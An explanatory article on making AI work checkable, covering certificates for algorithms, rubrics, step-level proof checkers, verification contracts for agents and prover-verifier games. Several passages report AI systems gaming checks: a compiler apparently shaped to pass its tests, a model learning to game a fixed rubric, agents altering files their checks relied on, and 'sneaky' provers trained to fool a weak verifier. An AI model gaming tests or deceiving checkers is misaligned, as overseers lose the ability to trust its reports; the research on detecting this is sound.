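# Making Hard-to-Judge AI Work Checkable

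## What it means to make work checkable

AI systems write programs, research reports, proofs and advice faster than people can carefully read them, often on subjects in which those people have less expertise than the system. Making such work checkable means changing what the system must hand over so that someone with less skill or time can still tell whether the work is right. The *solver* is the AI system or person that does the work, and the *checker* is the person, model or program that judges it.

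### A compiler that nobody has read

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code. Reading it once at 200 lines an hour would take 500 hours, and the reader could still miss most of the errors, because a compiler can handle nearly every input correctly but give wrong output for a few without any warning.

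Carlini put most of the effort into tests. The agents' compiler had to translate the programs in existing test suites into code that ran correctly, and it had to build real software, including the core of the Linux operating system. When the agents got stuck on Linux, Carlini brought in GCC, a long-established compiler, as a reference. A script compiled a random selection of the Linux files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the result worked, the fault lay outside the new compiler's selection; if it failed, the script narrowed the search. The tests broke the broad question of whether the compiler was any good into many small questions that a machine could answer. The compiler ended with a 99% pass rate on most of the suites.

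Compiler researchers also test with randomly generated programs. Regehr (2026), whose group wrote the generators Csmith and YARPGen, reports that in an early trial the new compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr cut failing YARPGen programs down to a few lines and had another AI system, OpenAI's Codex, fix each fault. After 11 fixes, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 new programs from each generator. If it still failed on more than 1 in 65,000 such programs, the chance of seeing no failures in that many would be below 5%. This bound applies only to the kinds of programs the generators write, and Regehr has no doubt that the compiler has more bugs outside that range.

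In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) judged from the source code that several design choices were aimed at passing tests, and that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite. Regehr's result suggests that the overfitting was not severe, since a compiler badly overfitted to its tests would have needed more than 11 repairs. But passing tests of this sort, however many, does not show that the design is good, which was Lattner's other concern. The tests also did not ensure that the compiler generates fast code. Carlini reports that its output is less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations turned off.

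### The terms, with a sorted list

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the work must satisfy. Namjoshi and Zuck, in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, use the simple example of sorting a list of numbers. The specification for sorting requires that the numbers in the output never decrease and that they are exactly the numbers in the input.

A checker can confirm that a sorted list is in order by reading through it once. Confirming that it contains the same numbers as the input is, without further help, about as hard as sorting the input again, so the *verification gap*, meaning how much easier it is to check a piece of work than to do it, is close to zero. The solver can make checking easier by also listing each output number's position in the input. For the input 7, 3, 5, the output is 3, 5, 7 and the list of positions is 2, 3, 1. The checker looks up each position,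 compares the numbers, and ticks the position off so that none counts twice. For a million numbers, sorting by comparison takes about 20 million comparisons, while the check takes a few million simple steps. The list of positions is a *certificate*, meaning additional output that lets the checker confirm a result without redoing the work.

*Soundness* is the property that wrong work does not pass. A test of order alone is unsound for sorting, because the output 3, 5, 5 would pass it. With the certificate that output fails, since both fives would have to come from position 3. *Completeness* is the property that right work, properly presented, does pass. A checker that rejects everything is sound and useless. In symbols, let *x* be the input, *y* the output, *w* the certificate and *V*(*x*, *y*, *w*) the checker's verdict:

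- Soundness: for all *x*, *y* and *w*, if *V*(*x*, *y*, *w*) accepts, then *y* meets the specification for *x*.
- Completeness: for every *x* and *y* that meet the specification, there is some *w* for which *V*(*x*, *y*, *w*) accepts.

Completeness guarantees that a certificate exists, but a solver may not be able to find it in any reasonable time. To certify that a computer program eventually stops, a solver can state how many steps the program takes, and the checker can run it for that many steps. If the program stops, the solver can find this number by running it and counting the steps. But no general method can decide for every program whether it stops, so while the program is still running, the solver may have no way to tell whether it will ever stop.

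*Coverage* is the share of what matters about a task that the check tests. The sorting check covers its whole specification. Carlini's tests covered whether compiled programs behaved correctly, but not how fast they ran or how readable the compiler's code was. Because coverage depends on what someone wanted, a check can be perfectly sound for its specification and still have poor coverage.

Finally, the *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a check's result to be reliable. For sorting, it includes the few lines of the checker, the machine that runs them, and the copy of the input that the checker consults. The last item is easy to overlook, but a solver that could overwrite that copy could replace it with 1, 2, 3 and pass the check by returning the same list. Designers try to keep the trusted base small. De Moura, who created the proof-checking system Lean, explains in *Lean*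 (2026) that it relies on a small trusted kernel and lets other programs check its proofs independently.

### Assumed and created checkability

An overseer can take a solver's answer as it comes and hope that judging it is easier than producing it. This works for some tasks, such as subtraction, which anyone can check by adding. In the sorting example, checking became easier than solving because the task changed to require a second piece of output from the solver, not because anyone found a better way to inspect the original output.

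Yes-or-no questions show most clearly how much can depend on that second piece. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives a short argument. Suppose a checker could reliably confirm a bare "yes" or "no" far faster than any solver could find the answer. Then a solver could submit both answers and report whichever the checker accepted, solving the problem in the time of two checks, which contradicts the supposition. A bare "yes" or "no" therefore leaves almost no verification gap, and a checker who wants a gap has to ask for more than the answer.

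### One example in full: splitting a network into two groups

McConnell and colleagues use a problem about networks to show how little it takes for a program to give a certificate along with its answer. The problem is whether the points of a network can be split into two groups with no link between points in the same group. For example, the points might be guests at a dinner with two tables, and the links might join pairs who must not sit together. A conventional program prints only "yes" or "no".

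Let the points be A to F and the links A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A, D–E and E–F. The solver proceeds as follows.

1. It colours A red.
2. It takes any coloured point it has not yet dealt with, gives the opposite colour to each uncoloured neighbour, and records which point each colour came from. It repeats this until every point has a colour. (A network in separate pieces needs a fresh start in each piece.)
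3. It goes through the links and looks for one whose two ends have the same colour.

Here the solver colours B and D blue, then C and E red, then F blue. No link joins two points of the same colour, so the solver answers "yes" and gives the checker two groups, A, C, E and B, D, F. The checker goes through the six links once and confirms that each joins a point in one group to a point in the other.

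If we add a link B–F, both its ends are blue. The solver traces their colours back to A, where the two trails meet. F got its colour from E, E from D, and D from A, while B got its colour directly from A. With the new link, these trails form the five-link loop A–D–E–F–B–A. The solver answers "no" and gives the loop to the checker, which confirms that all five links exist in the network, that the loop ends where it began, and that five is odd.

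A loop with an odd number of steps rules out a valid split, whatever the rest of the network looks like. In a valid split, the groups must alternate along the loop. Going around the loop from A back to A takes an odd number of steps, so A would have to be in both groups.

The check is sound for both "yes" and "no" answers, because a network with an odd loop has no valid split. It is also complete, because the solver's procedure always ends with either a split or an odd loop. The checker can be certain that a particular odd loop rules out a split without ever having seen a proof that every unsplittable network contains one. If the solver answers "no" and gives a loop of four links, the checker rejects it, even though "no" may be correct. A failed check means that the answer or its certificate is wrong, but doesn't show which.

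In this example, the solver and the checker each need only about one pass over the network, so the certificate saves little time. But it lets the checker verify the answer without trusting the solver's program, or even seeing it. On harder problems, the checker is also much simpler than the solver. McConnell and colleagues report a 280-line program for pairing off as many linked points as possible, with a 26-line checker. Their program for deciding whether a network can be drawn without crossing links has 900 lines, and its checkers have 130.

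### Where the idea comes from

Evidence of this kind is older than computers. For 30 and 12, the extended form of Euclid's method gives the greatest common divisor, 6, and also the equation 6 = 1 × 30 − 2 × 12. Any number that divides both 30 and 12 must divide the right-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) began a general theory of program checking. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* gives the two conditions a checker must meet. If a program is right on every input, the checker must pass it on every input. If the program is wrong on the input being checked, the checker must report this with very high probability. If the program is right on that input but wrong on another, the checker may give either verdict. Blum and Kannan mostly took programs as they were and let the checker run them on further inputs.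 This resembles interactive proofs, where a checker questions the solver.

The demand that the solver supply the evidence came from a bug in LEDA, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher's software library. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that LEDA had declared impossible to draw without crossing links, together with a drawing in which no links crossed. The published algorithm was correct, but the program contained an error that took them some days to find. They concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way its user can easily check, and rebuilt much of LEDA on that principle. In his slides *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn traces the name "certifying algorithm" to a 2003 paper.

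A certificate must be easy to check, and McConnell and colleagues add that it must also be easy to see why a valid certificate proves the answer right. A complete log of the solver's computation meets only the first requirement. A checker can confirm that every step took place, but to know that the steps lead to a correct result, it would have to prove the whole program correct. The transcript of an AI agent's session has the same limitation, however long it is.

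They also prove that every deterministic program that has to handle all inputs has a certifying version that is slower by at most a constant factor, provided someone already has a formal proof that the program is correct. The certificate consists of that proof, the program and a record of the run. This result is encouraging because it shows that certifying versions exist, but they admit that the construction is not a practical recipe. There is still no routine method for finding a natural certificate for a new problem.

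### What it costs

The first drawback is that a solver required to present its work in a checkable form may get fewer answers right than one without that requirement. When the checkable form is an explanation that a weaker checker can follow, researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

Namjoshi and Zuck report that a machine-checked proof of a 1,000-line compiler component took roughly 10,000 lines of proof script and more than a person-year. For the same kind of component, code that emits a certificate on each run took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. That is much less work, but each certificate covers only one run and must be checked, whereas the proof covers every future run. Certificates can also slow the solver down. LEDA's test for crossing-free drawings takes 2 to 10 times as long with them. The best certifying method known in 2010 for deciding whether a network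 stays connected after the loss of any two points needed time proportional to the square of the number of points, while ordinary methods needed time proportional to the size of the network.

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) distinguishes three kinds of task. In some, such as arithmetic, the input determines the right output. In others, such as medical diagnosis, missing information would determine it. In the third kind, such as open-ended advice, no information would, because correctness depends partly on the reader. This distinction is useful, but it concerns whether a right answer exists, and a right answer can exist without anyone being able to confirm it easily, as with a compiler for a language that has a written standard. What a check leaves out is its hardest drawback to quantify, and even a perfect check can leave out something people care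 about. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) notes that the checks on the 17-million-line formal proof of November 2026 established that it proves the statement but did not explain the proof.

### The restructuring moves

Each way of creating checkability asks the solver for something different.

| Move | What the solver must supply | What the checker does |
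|---|---|---|
| Followable reasoning | Steps small and plain enough for a weaker checker | Follows each step and looks for a gap |
| Quotes | The exact passage behind each factual claim | Finds the passage and judges whether it supports the claim |
| Runnable programs | The calculation as code, with its inputs | Reads the code, which is shorter than the work it does, and runs it |
| Tests | Work that behaves as required on stated cases | Runs the cases, including some the solver has not seen |
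| Formal proof | The claim and every step in a formal language | Runs a proof-checking program and reads the claim |
| Answers under questioning | A fixed record of a computation and replies to random questions about it | Tests whether the replies fit together |
| Predictions | Probabilities for events with a date and a rule for settling them | Waits, then scores the forecasts |

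## Deciding which parts of a task can be checked

A long piece of AI work seldom suits only one of these moves. A single paragraph of a report may contain a total that a program can recompute, a quotation that someone can look up and a prediction that nobody can settle yet. Whoever designs the oversight therefore has to sort the task into parts, which takes four steps:

1. Write down the acceptance criteria before seeing any answer.
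2. Break the expected output into claims that can each be right or wrong on their own.
3. For each claim, ask what evidence would settle it, who could check that evidence, when, and at what cost.
4. Mark what remains a matter of judgment, and decide whose judgment it is.

The criteria come first because a reader who starts from the finished work can check every claim in it and still miss what it leaves out.

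### A report on water pipes

Suppose a city with 800 km of water mains asks an AI system which of them to replace. (All the figures are fictional.) Before the report arrives, the city's engineers write down four requirements. It must use the city's own repair records, keep to a budget of $60 million, compare replacement with at least one cheaper remedy, and list the houses that still have lead pipes connecting them to the mains in question. The AI system recommends replacing all 40 km of cast-iron mains from before 1940, starting in the old town. The engineers sort its claims like this:

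| Claim | What would settle it | Who checks, when and at what cost |
|---|---|---|
| The city has 40 km of cast-iron mains from before 1940 | The pipe register, plus a few test pits to see whether the register is right | A clerk, in an hour; the pits take a week and $20,000 |
| These mains had 20 of last year's 100 breaks | The repair records | A short program, in seconds, once an analyst has spent a day matching repairs to pipes |
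| Replacement costs $1.5 million per km, or $60 million in all | Recent contracts for similar streets | A cost engineer, in a day |
| The mains break because they are corroded | Laboratory tests on pieces of pipe | A laboratory, in six weeks, for $30,000 |
| Lining the old mains would be worse value than replacing them | Costs and lifetimes of lined pipes in other cities | An independent engineer, in a week, with some room for disagreement |
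| Replacement will prevent 18 breaks a year | Breaks on the same streets afterwards | Anyone, but only years later; until then it is a forecast that the city can record and score |
| The old town should come first | No evidence alone | The city council |

Twenty breaks on 40 km is 0.5 per km, and 80 on the other 760 km is about 0.1 per km, so the old mains break nearly five times as often per km. That check is quick, but it doesn't show that new pipes are the right remedy. If pressure surges cause the breaks, a few valves might prevent them for far less money. The laboratory tests are slow, but they are probably the check most worth doing, since the case for spending $60 million depends on the result.

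The table has no row for the lead connections because the report contains nothing about them. The engineers notice the gap only because they wrote the requirement down.

Majumdar distinguishes missing information from questions that no information would settle. The corrosion claim is a case of missing information, though it may look like a matter of opinion, because a laboratory can test it. No information would settle whether the old town should come first, since that depends on how the city weighs burst pipes against closed streets. The engineers can still separate out the factual part, such as how many homes each break leaves without water, so that the council only has to weigh the options.

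### What makes a claim easy to check

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) lists five properties of tasks that are easy to verify. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality, and the check can rank solutions by how good they are. A sudoku has most of these properties. Other tasks are much harder to check. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years.

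Wei wants to explain which tasks developers can easily train AI systems to do, so the list includes checking many solutions at once. A city with one report can do without that but still needs a check that tracks quality. The forecast of 18 fewer breaks is a poor check because a mild winter would also reduce breaks.

Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem, and with a good test suite, nobody has to read the code line by line. Preparation sometimes helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking an answer to "name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may not be on it. The city could prepare by attaching a pipe number to every repair record before commissioning any report. This takes the same amount of work whether one report or fifty will use the records, so it is most worthwhile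 when the city expects to commission more reports.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a test of such preparation, in which a leading model turned each exam's official answers and points into a marking scheme, once per exam. With the scheme, small, cheap models gave the same scores as the most expensive ones. Without it, the graders gave higher scores and disagreed more. But nearly all the benefit came from the official answers, which a city asking for advice does not have.

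### Contracts fixed before the work is seen

An agent that writes its own checks can build its misunderstandings into them. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to schedule 36 operations in a hospital with a single robotic scope. Neither its program nor its checks included the rule that two operations cannot use the scope at once, so an impossible schedule passed. The paper's system instead builds its checks from the task description and records which requirements each one covers. If some remain uncovered, a separate model with no memory of the earlier work looks for violations. The system passed 46 of 107 planning tasks, compared with 38 for a standard agent using the same model. The comparison did not hold computing effort equal, and the team had used results on these tasks while developing the system.

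*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the four-step procedure for work that AI agents do on a computer. One model turns the finished work into a *claim graph*, a network with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. Another writes the *contract*, the list of conditions that the result must meet. This second model is given the task and some information about the computer's state before the work began, but not the answer, so the solver cannot narrow the goal to, say, passing the tests it was given. A critic then looks for a case where every condition holds but the task is not done, and for one where the task is done but a condition fails.

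Other models propose a check for each condition, run it and review the outcome. An ordinary program combines the outcomes into a verdict: verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted. A check that crashes counts as no evidence. An intermediate claim can't rank higher than the weakest claim it relies on, but the final result is exempt, because a program can work even if the agent's explanation of it is wrong. This exemption suits software because the checker can run it. With advice such as the pipe report, there is little to check besides the argument, and a refuted premise may leave the recommendation with no support.

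Sun and colleagues had the system pick the best of five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. It picked a successful attempt on 80 tasks, compared with 74 when the same model scored the attempts from their transcripts. The maximum was 86, since three tasks had no successful attempt. They counted a pick as successful if any attempt tied for first place had succeeded, which may inflate the score of a method with few ranks, because it produces more ties.

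Sun and colleagues also gave an agent the results of the checks while it was working. It solved 11 of 12 hard mathematics problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 software-security tasks instead of 37. Checking made the runs take about ten times as long, and they did not test the unaided agent with comparable extra computing.

The system's mistakes show where a contract can fail. On two tasks, it approved failed work because its checks relied on files that the agent had changed. The sorting checker could make the same mistake if the solver could overwrite the checker's copy of the input. On two other tasks, the system applied a condition too literally. For example, it rejected a working video program for using a standard module that the task had not listed.

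In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose making such a contract a precondition for delegating work. Under their "contract-first decomposition", a system that delegates a task must keep splitting any part whose result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, until each part matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. They would skip the procedure for small, low-stakes tasks, where the effort could outweigh the task's value. They report no experiments.

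Splitting a task has two limits, both visible in the pipe report. First, however finely the engineers divide the question of where to start, the council still has to weigh the considerations. Second, the conclusion can be wrong even if every part is right. The break count and the cost estimate might both be accurate but refer to different sets of pipes, so someone still has to check that the parts together support the conclusion.

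### How experts turn a vague standard into items

When many answers need grading, the criteria are usually written as a *rubric*, a list of items that a grader applies one by one. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, which 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop. It contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics from physicians. For a question about chest pain, a grader might check whether the answer tells the user to call an ambulance, rather than judge whether the answer is good overall.

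In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. They wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its authors. Each rubric is a tree whose top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. They split this into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. Whenever they split a requirement, meeting all the smaller ones had to mean meeting the original.

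The 20 rubric trees end in 8,316 pass-or-fail items, about 416 per paper. Some cover whether the code for an experiment exists, others whether it ran or whether its results match the paper's. Starace and colleagues run the agent's code again on a fresh machine so that graders can tell computed results from numbers the agent typed in. Each rubric took several weeks to produce, and grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours. A model graded an attempt for about $66. Its F1 score against human grading was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing scored 0.49.

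Models can also write rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 rubric items for each question and used the resulting grades to train another model. In one version, essential items had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, and the score was the weight of the items met divided by the total weight. Training worked best when the grader saw the rubric but gave a single overall mark. On HealthBench, this did up to 31% better than training on marks given without a rubric.

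A fixed list of general rubric items did worse than items written for each question. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, a model could replace the experts in writing rubrics, but it did better when it had reference answers to work from. Training with the physicians' rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics the model wrote from reference answers and 32.0% for those it wrote without them.

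### How well graders agree

Rubrics reduce disagreement between graders but don't eliminate it. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade written law answers, cites a German mock exam where the grades for the same script spread over 5.25 points without a marking scheme and 2.94 points with one. On 34 HealthBench criteria, the model GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

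But the physicians often disagreed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes about 82% of the variation in their verdicts to the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, while genuine ambiguity made no difference. Some disagreements that look like differences of judgment may therefore come from missing information, though this explained only about 3% of the variation.

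Agreement among model graders is weak evidence that they are right. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model more clearly word the rubric items on which five model graders disagreed most. On news summaries, the graders' agreement with each other rose from about 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

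### What rubrics leave out

Adding up the scores for rubric items can hide a fatal error. An answer that misses only one essential item still scores 2 out of 3 points, or 67%, on a rubric that uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights and has two essential items, one important item and one optional item. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model graded three AI-written legal judgments using the examiners' criteria and the correct analysis. The model gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A rubric can name in advance the errors that fail an answer outright, but the study did not test whether doing so would have caught the errors in these judgments.

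An incomplete rubric can also lead graders to reject good work that its writers did not foresee. In Nagl's example, one legal question carries 4 points, and a further question, worth 6, arises only if the answer to the first is yes. A candidate with a sound argument for "no" can earn at most 4 of the 10 points. Similarly, an AI system that found good reasons to install valves would lose points under a rubric about the cost of new pipes. If a defect emerges during grading, Nagl's rule is to correct the rubric in a new, documented version and regrade every affected answer.

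Some grading standards are never written down. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that model graders fall short where a rubric level seems to depend on human raters' unwritten habits, such as comparing a learner's essay with those of other learners.

Rubrics can also miss overall quality. Nagl reports a test in which lawyers judged answers written at three levels of quality. Their rankings correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared answers in pairs, but at only 0.15 when they used rubrics. Nagl cautions that the three levels were artificial and differed in every respect at once, which favors comparison. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that small models could compare several of their own stories and pick one better than they usually write. They also found that a model in training learns to game a fixed rubric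 within a few hundred steps. So for the parts of a task marked as judgment, it can help to ask the solver for two versions and compare them, although a preference alone doesn't explain why one version is better.

### How many errors get through

Suppose 20% of reports contain a serious error, 60% of those errors lie in the part that the check covers, the check catches 90% of the errors it covers, and it rejects no good report. Of 1,000 reports, 200 are wrong. The check covers the errors in 120 of them and catches 108. It accepts the other 892, of which 92 are wrong, so the error rate falls only by about half, from 20% to 10.3%.

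In general, if *p* is the share of reports that are wrong, *c* the coverage and *s* the share of covered errors that the check catches, then the share of accepted reports that are wrong is

*p*(1 − *cs*) / (1 − *pcs*).

Here *s* measures how close the check comes to soundness on the part it covers. With *p* at 20%, the formula gives:

| Coverage | Catches 70% of covered errors | Catches 90% | Catches 100% |
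|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.5% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| 60% | 12.7% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 7.0% | 2.4% | 0% |

If a check covers only the parts of a task where 60% of errors occur, 9.1% of accepted reports will be wrong even if it catches every error in those parts. Adding a second, independent check of the same parts raises the catch rate there from 90% to 99%, but still leaves 9.2% of accepted reports wrong. Extending the original check to cover 90% of errors lowers that figure to 4.5%.

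Rejecting good work raises the share of bad reports among those accepted. If the original check also rejected 10% of good reports, it would reject 80 good ones along with the 108 bad ones, and the share would rise to 11.3%.

Coverage in this calculation is a share of serious errors, not of claims. The city's engineers can check most of the rows in their table before the work starts. But if AI systems mostly go wrong by omitting things or choosing the wrong remedy, checking those rows may cover far less than half of the serious errors. To estimate coverage, the city could have experts examine a random sample of accepted reports in full and count the serious errors that the check missed.

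## Asking for reasoning that a weaker checker can follow

After dividing a task into claims, the checker still has to check the argument that connects them. The most direct way to make an argument checkable is to have the solver write it out in steps small enough for a weaker checker to follow.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a simple example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? If a solver answers only "75", the checker has to solve the problem again. In one of OpenAI's samples, the solver also wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and that her father is 5 × 15 = 75. To find the mistake, the checker only has to compare "three times as old" with the 5 in the first product. The second step is correct given the first, and the right answer is 45.

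Splitting an argument into steps also reduces how much the checker must keep in mind. To check step 30, it needs only the few earlier results that step 30 uses, and it can take them as given if it has checked them separately. If every step follows from the problem and the steps before it, the conclusion follows from the problem, so a checker that can verify each step can verify the conclusion even if it could never have found the argument.

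But false alarms add up. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will reject about 40% of correct 50-step arguments (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

### Grading steps or grading answers

Research on checking steps began with school mathematics, where a program can grade the final answer and people can grade the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training models with each kind of feedback. Grading the steps hardly changed how often the final answer was right. Models trained only on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, and models trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong.

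When models had learned from final answers alone, at least 12.4% of their solutions with the right final answer contained a wrong reasoning step, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained with feedback on steps. These rates are rough because the human raters often disagreed. Requiring both raters to object to a step would lower the 12.4% to 2.1%, and accepting a single objection would raise it to 22.8%.

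In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained checkers instead of solvers, using harder competition problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and a checker learned to predict the labels. It multiplied the probabilities that each step was right to get the probability that the whole solution was right, so ten steps at 95% each gave a score of 60%. When the checker chose the highest-scoring of many candidate solutions, the answer was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat a checker trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of candidates.

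The two checkers were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used the large step checker to label one set of solutions in both ways, then trained smaller checkers on the results. Step labels still worked better. A checker trained on final answers does especially badly when an automatic grader supplies the labels, because that grader marks wrong reasoning as correct if it ends in the right answer.

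### What step checkers can do now

Proofs have to be graded by their steps because they have no final number to compare. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematics experts label 1,860 steps in 200 AI-written solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. Labelling and review took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. Checking hard mathematics therefore takes people a long time even when it is written in steps.

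The best model tested, GPT-5, had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on correct steps and accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 scored only 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step or say there was none. Weaker models accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught only about 14% of wrong ones.

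A year later, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, tested newer models on these solutions and on other proofs. They also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as a checker. The table's first two columns give balanced accuracy on whole solutions, and the last gives the share of proofs on which the checker labelled every step correctly.

| Checker | Hard2Verify | Olympiad proofs graded by experts | LeanPRM's own test |
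|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 83.2% | 75.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 80.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0% | 81.8% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on labels from Lean | 72.8% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels | 63.1% | 57.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 37.1% | 53.8% | 48.2% |

GPT-5 had scored 89.7% on whole Hard2Verify solutions in 2025. The two teams used different prompts, but there is no sign that checking improved as quickly as solving did that year.

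The small model's training labels required no human effort. Another model wrote each step of a proof in both English and the formal language of Lean, a proof-checking system. Lean ran the formal steps in order. When one failed, the matching English step and every step after it were labelled wrong. A second model filtered out failures that came only from the formal syntax. The trained checker read only the English. These labels are noisy. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit 30 flagged steps from each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, and it judged 13 in each class to be sound. On an older and easier benchmark, the human labels gave better results.

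*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines how checkers go wrong. Small open models came within about 11 points of the best model in balanced accuracy (76.6% against 87.7%), but they changed their verdicts more often when asked again and accepted more flawed proofs. Sometimes a checker repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. At other times it filled a gap with its own argument, then passed the proof as if the solver had supplied that argument. One useful instruction made use of this gap-filling by telling the checker to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Calling the smallest Qwen model tested 12 times with eight different instructions, and accepting a proof only if at least eight calls agreed, raised its score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs.

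A strict checker may reject correct proofs. Telling models to grade strictly, step by step, made them reject many correct proofs in Naik and colleagues' tests. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, required a model to expand every step and justify every outside result it used. On 21 research-level proofs, this method caught all 10 invalid ones, while reading each proof as a whole caught 8. However, the strict method failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. One of these relied on a convention that specialists take for granted and never write down. A solver writing for a weaker checker would have to state such conventions.

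### Training a solver against a small checker

These checkers all judge the solver's work without influencing how it is produced. A developer could also reward the solver for steps that a checker approves, but the solver may then learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of learned step graders.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, make the search for such mistakes part of the training. In their game, the solver (the "prover") is a large model and the checker (the "verifier") a much smaller one. Both practise on school word problems with known answers, and each has its own half of the problems. A round goes like this:

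1. The checker learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the original solver and from every earlier round.
2. The solver practises in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the checker scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the checker scores highly.
3. The new solutions, including the ones that fooled the checker, go into the mixture for the next round. Both models then start again from their original state, so only the mixture changes.

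A trick that worked in one round becomes training material for the next checker, and the sneaky solver has to find another. Ideally, the game ends with two conditions in place. Let *h* be the helpful solver and *v* the checker's verdict, where 1 means accept and 0 means reject:

- Completeness: for every problem *x*, *h*(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem *x* and every solver *s* of the same model family, if *s*(*x*) is incorrect, then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0.

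Kirchner and colleagues prove that these conditions hold exactly when the game is in equilibrium, meaning that the checker commits to its verdicts first, the solver makes its best reply, and neither would gain by changing its strategy. The proof assumes a solver that could give any response. Language models only approximate such a solver, so the game doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that interactive proofs do. Soundness also covers only solvers like the one in training, and "correct" means only that the final answer is right, so a solution that reaches 45 through nonsensical reasoning still counts as correct.

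The checker became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers solely to deceive it. After the first round, when checkers had used a hundredth of the solver's computing power in their original training, no attacker found a weakness within 8,000 training steps. Checkers with a thousandth remained vulnerable for several more rounds. At a ten-thousandth, the training became unstable. A checker as large as the solver did not become more robust from round to round.

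### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether this training helps people judge solutions. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. When the solver was trained only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer, combined several ways of solving the problem and eventually became almost unreadable. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less heavily optimised solutions. The helpful solver's solutions became easier to judge over successive rounds of training. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as the original model's solutions, although no person had trained the solver to be clear.

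The evidence on deception is weaker. People also got worse at spotting the errors in sneaky solutions from later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with 10 people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result.

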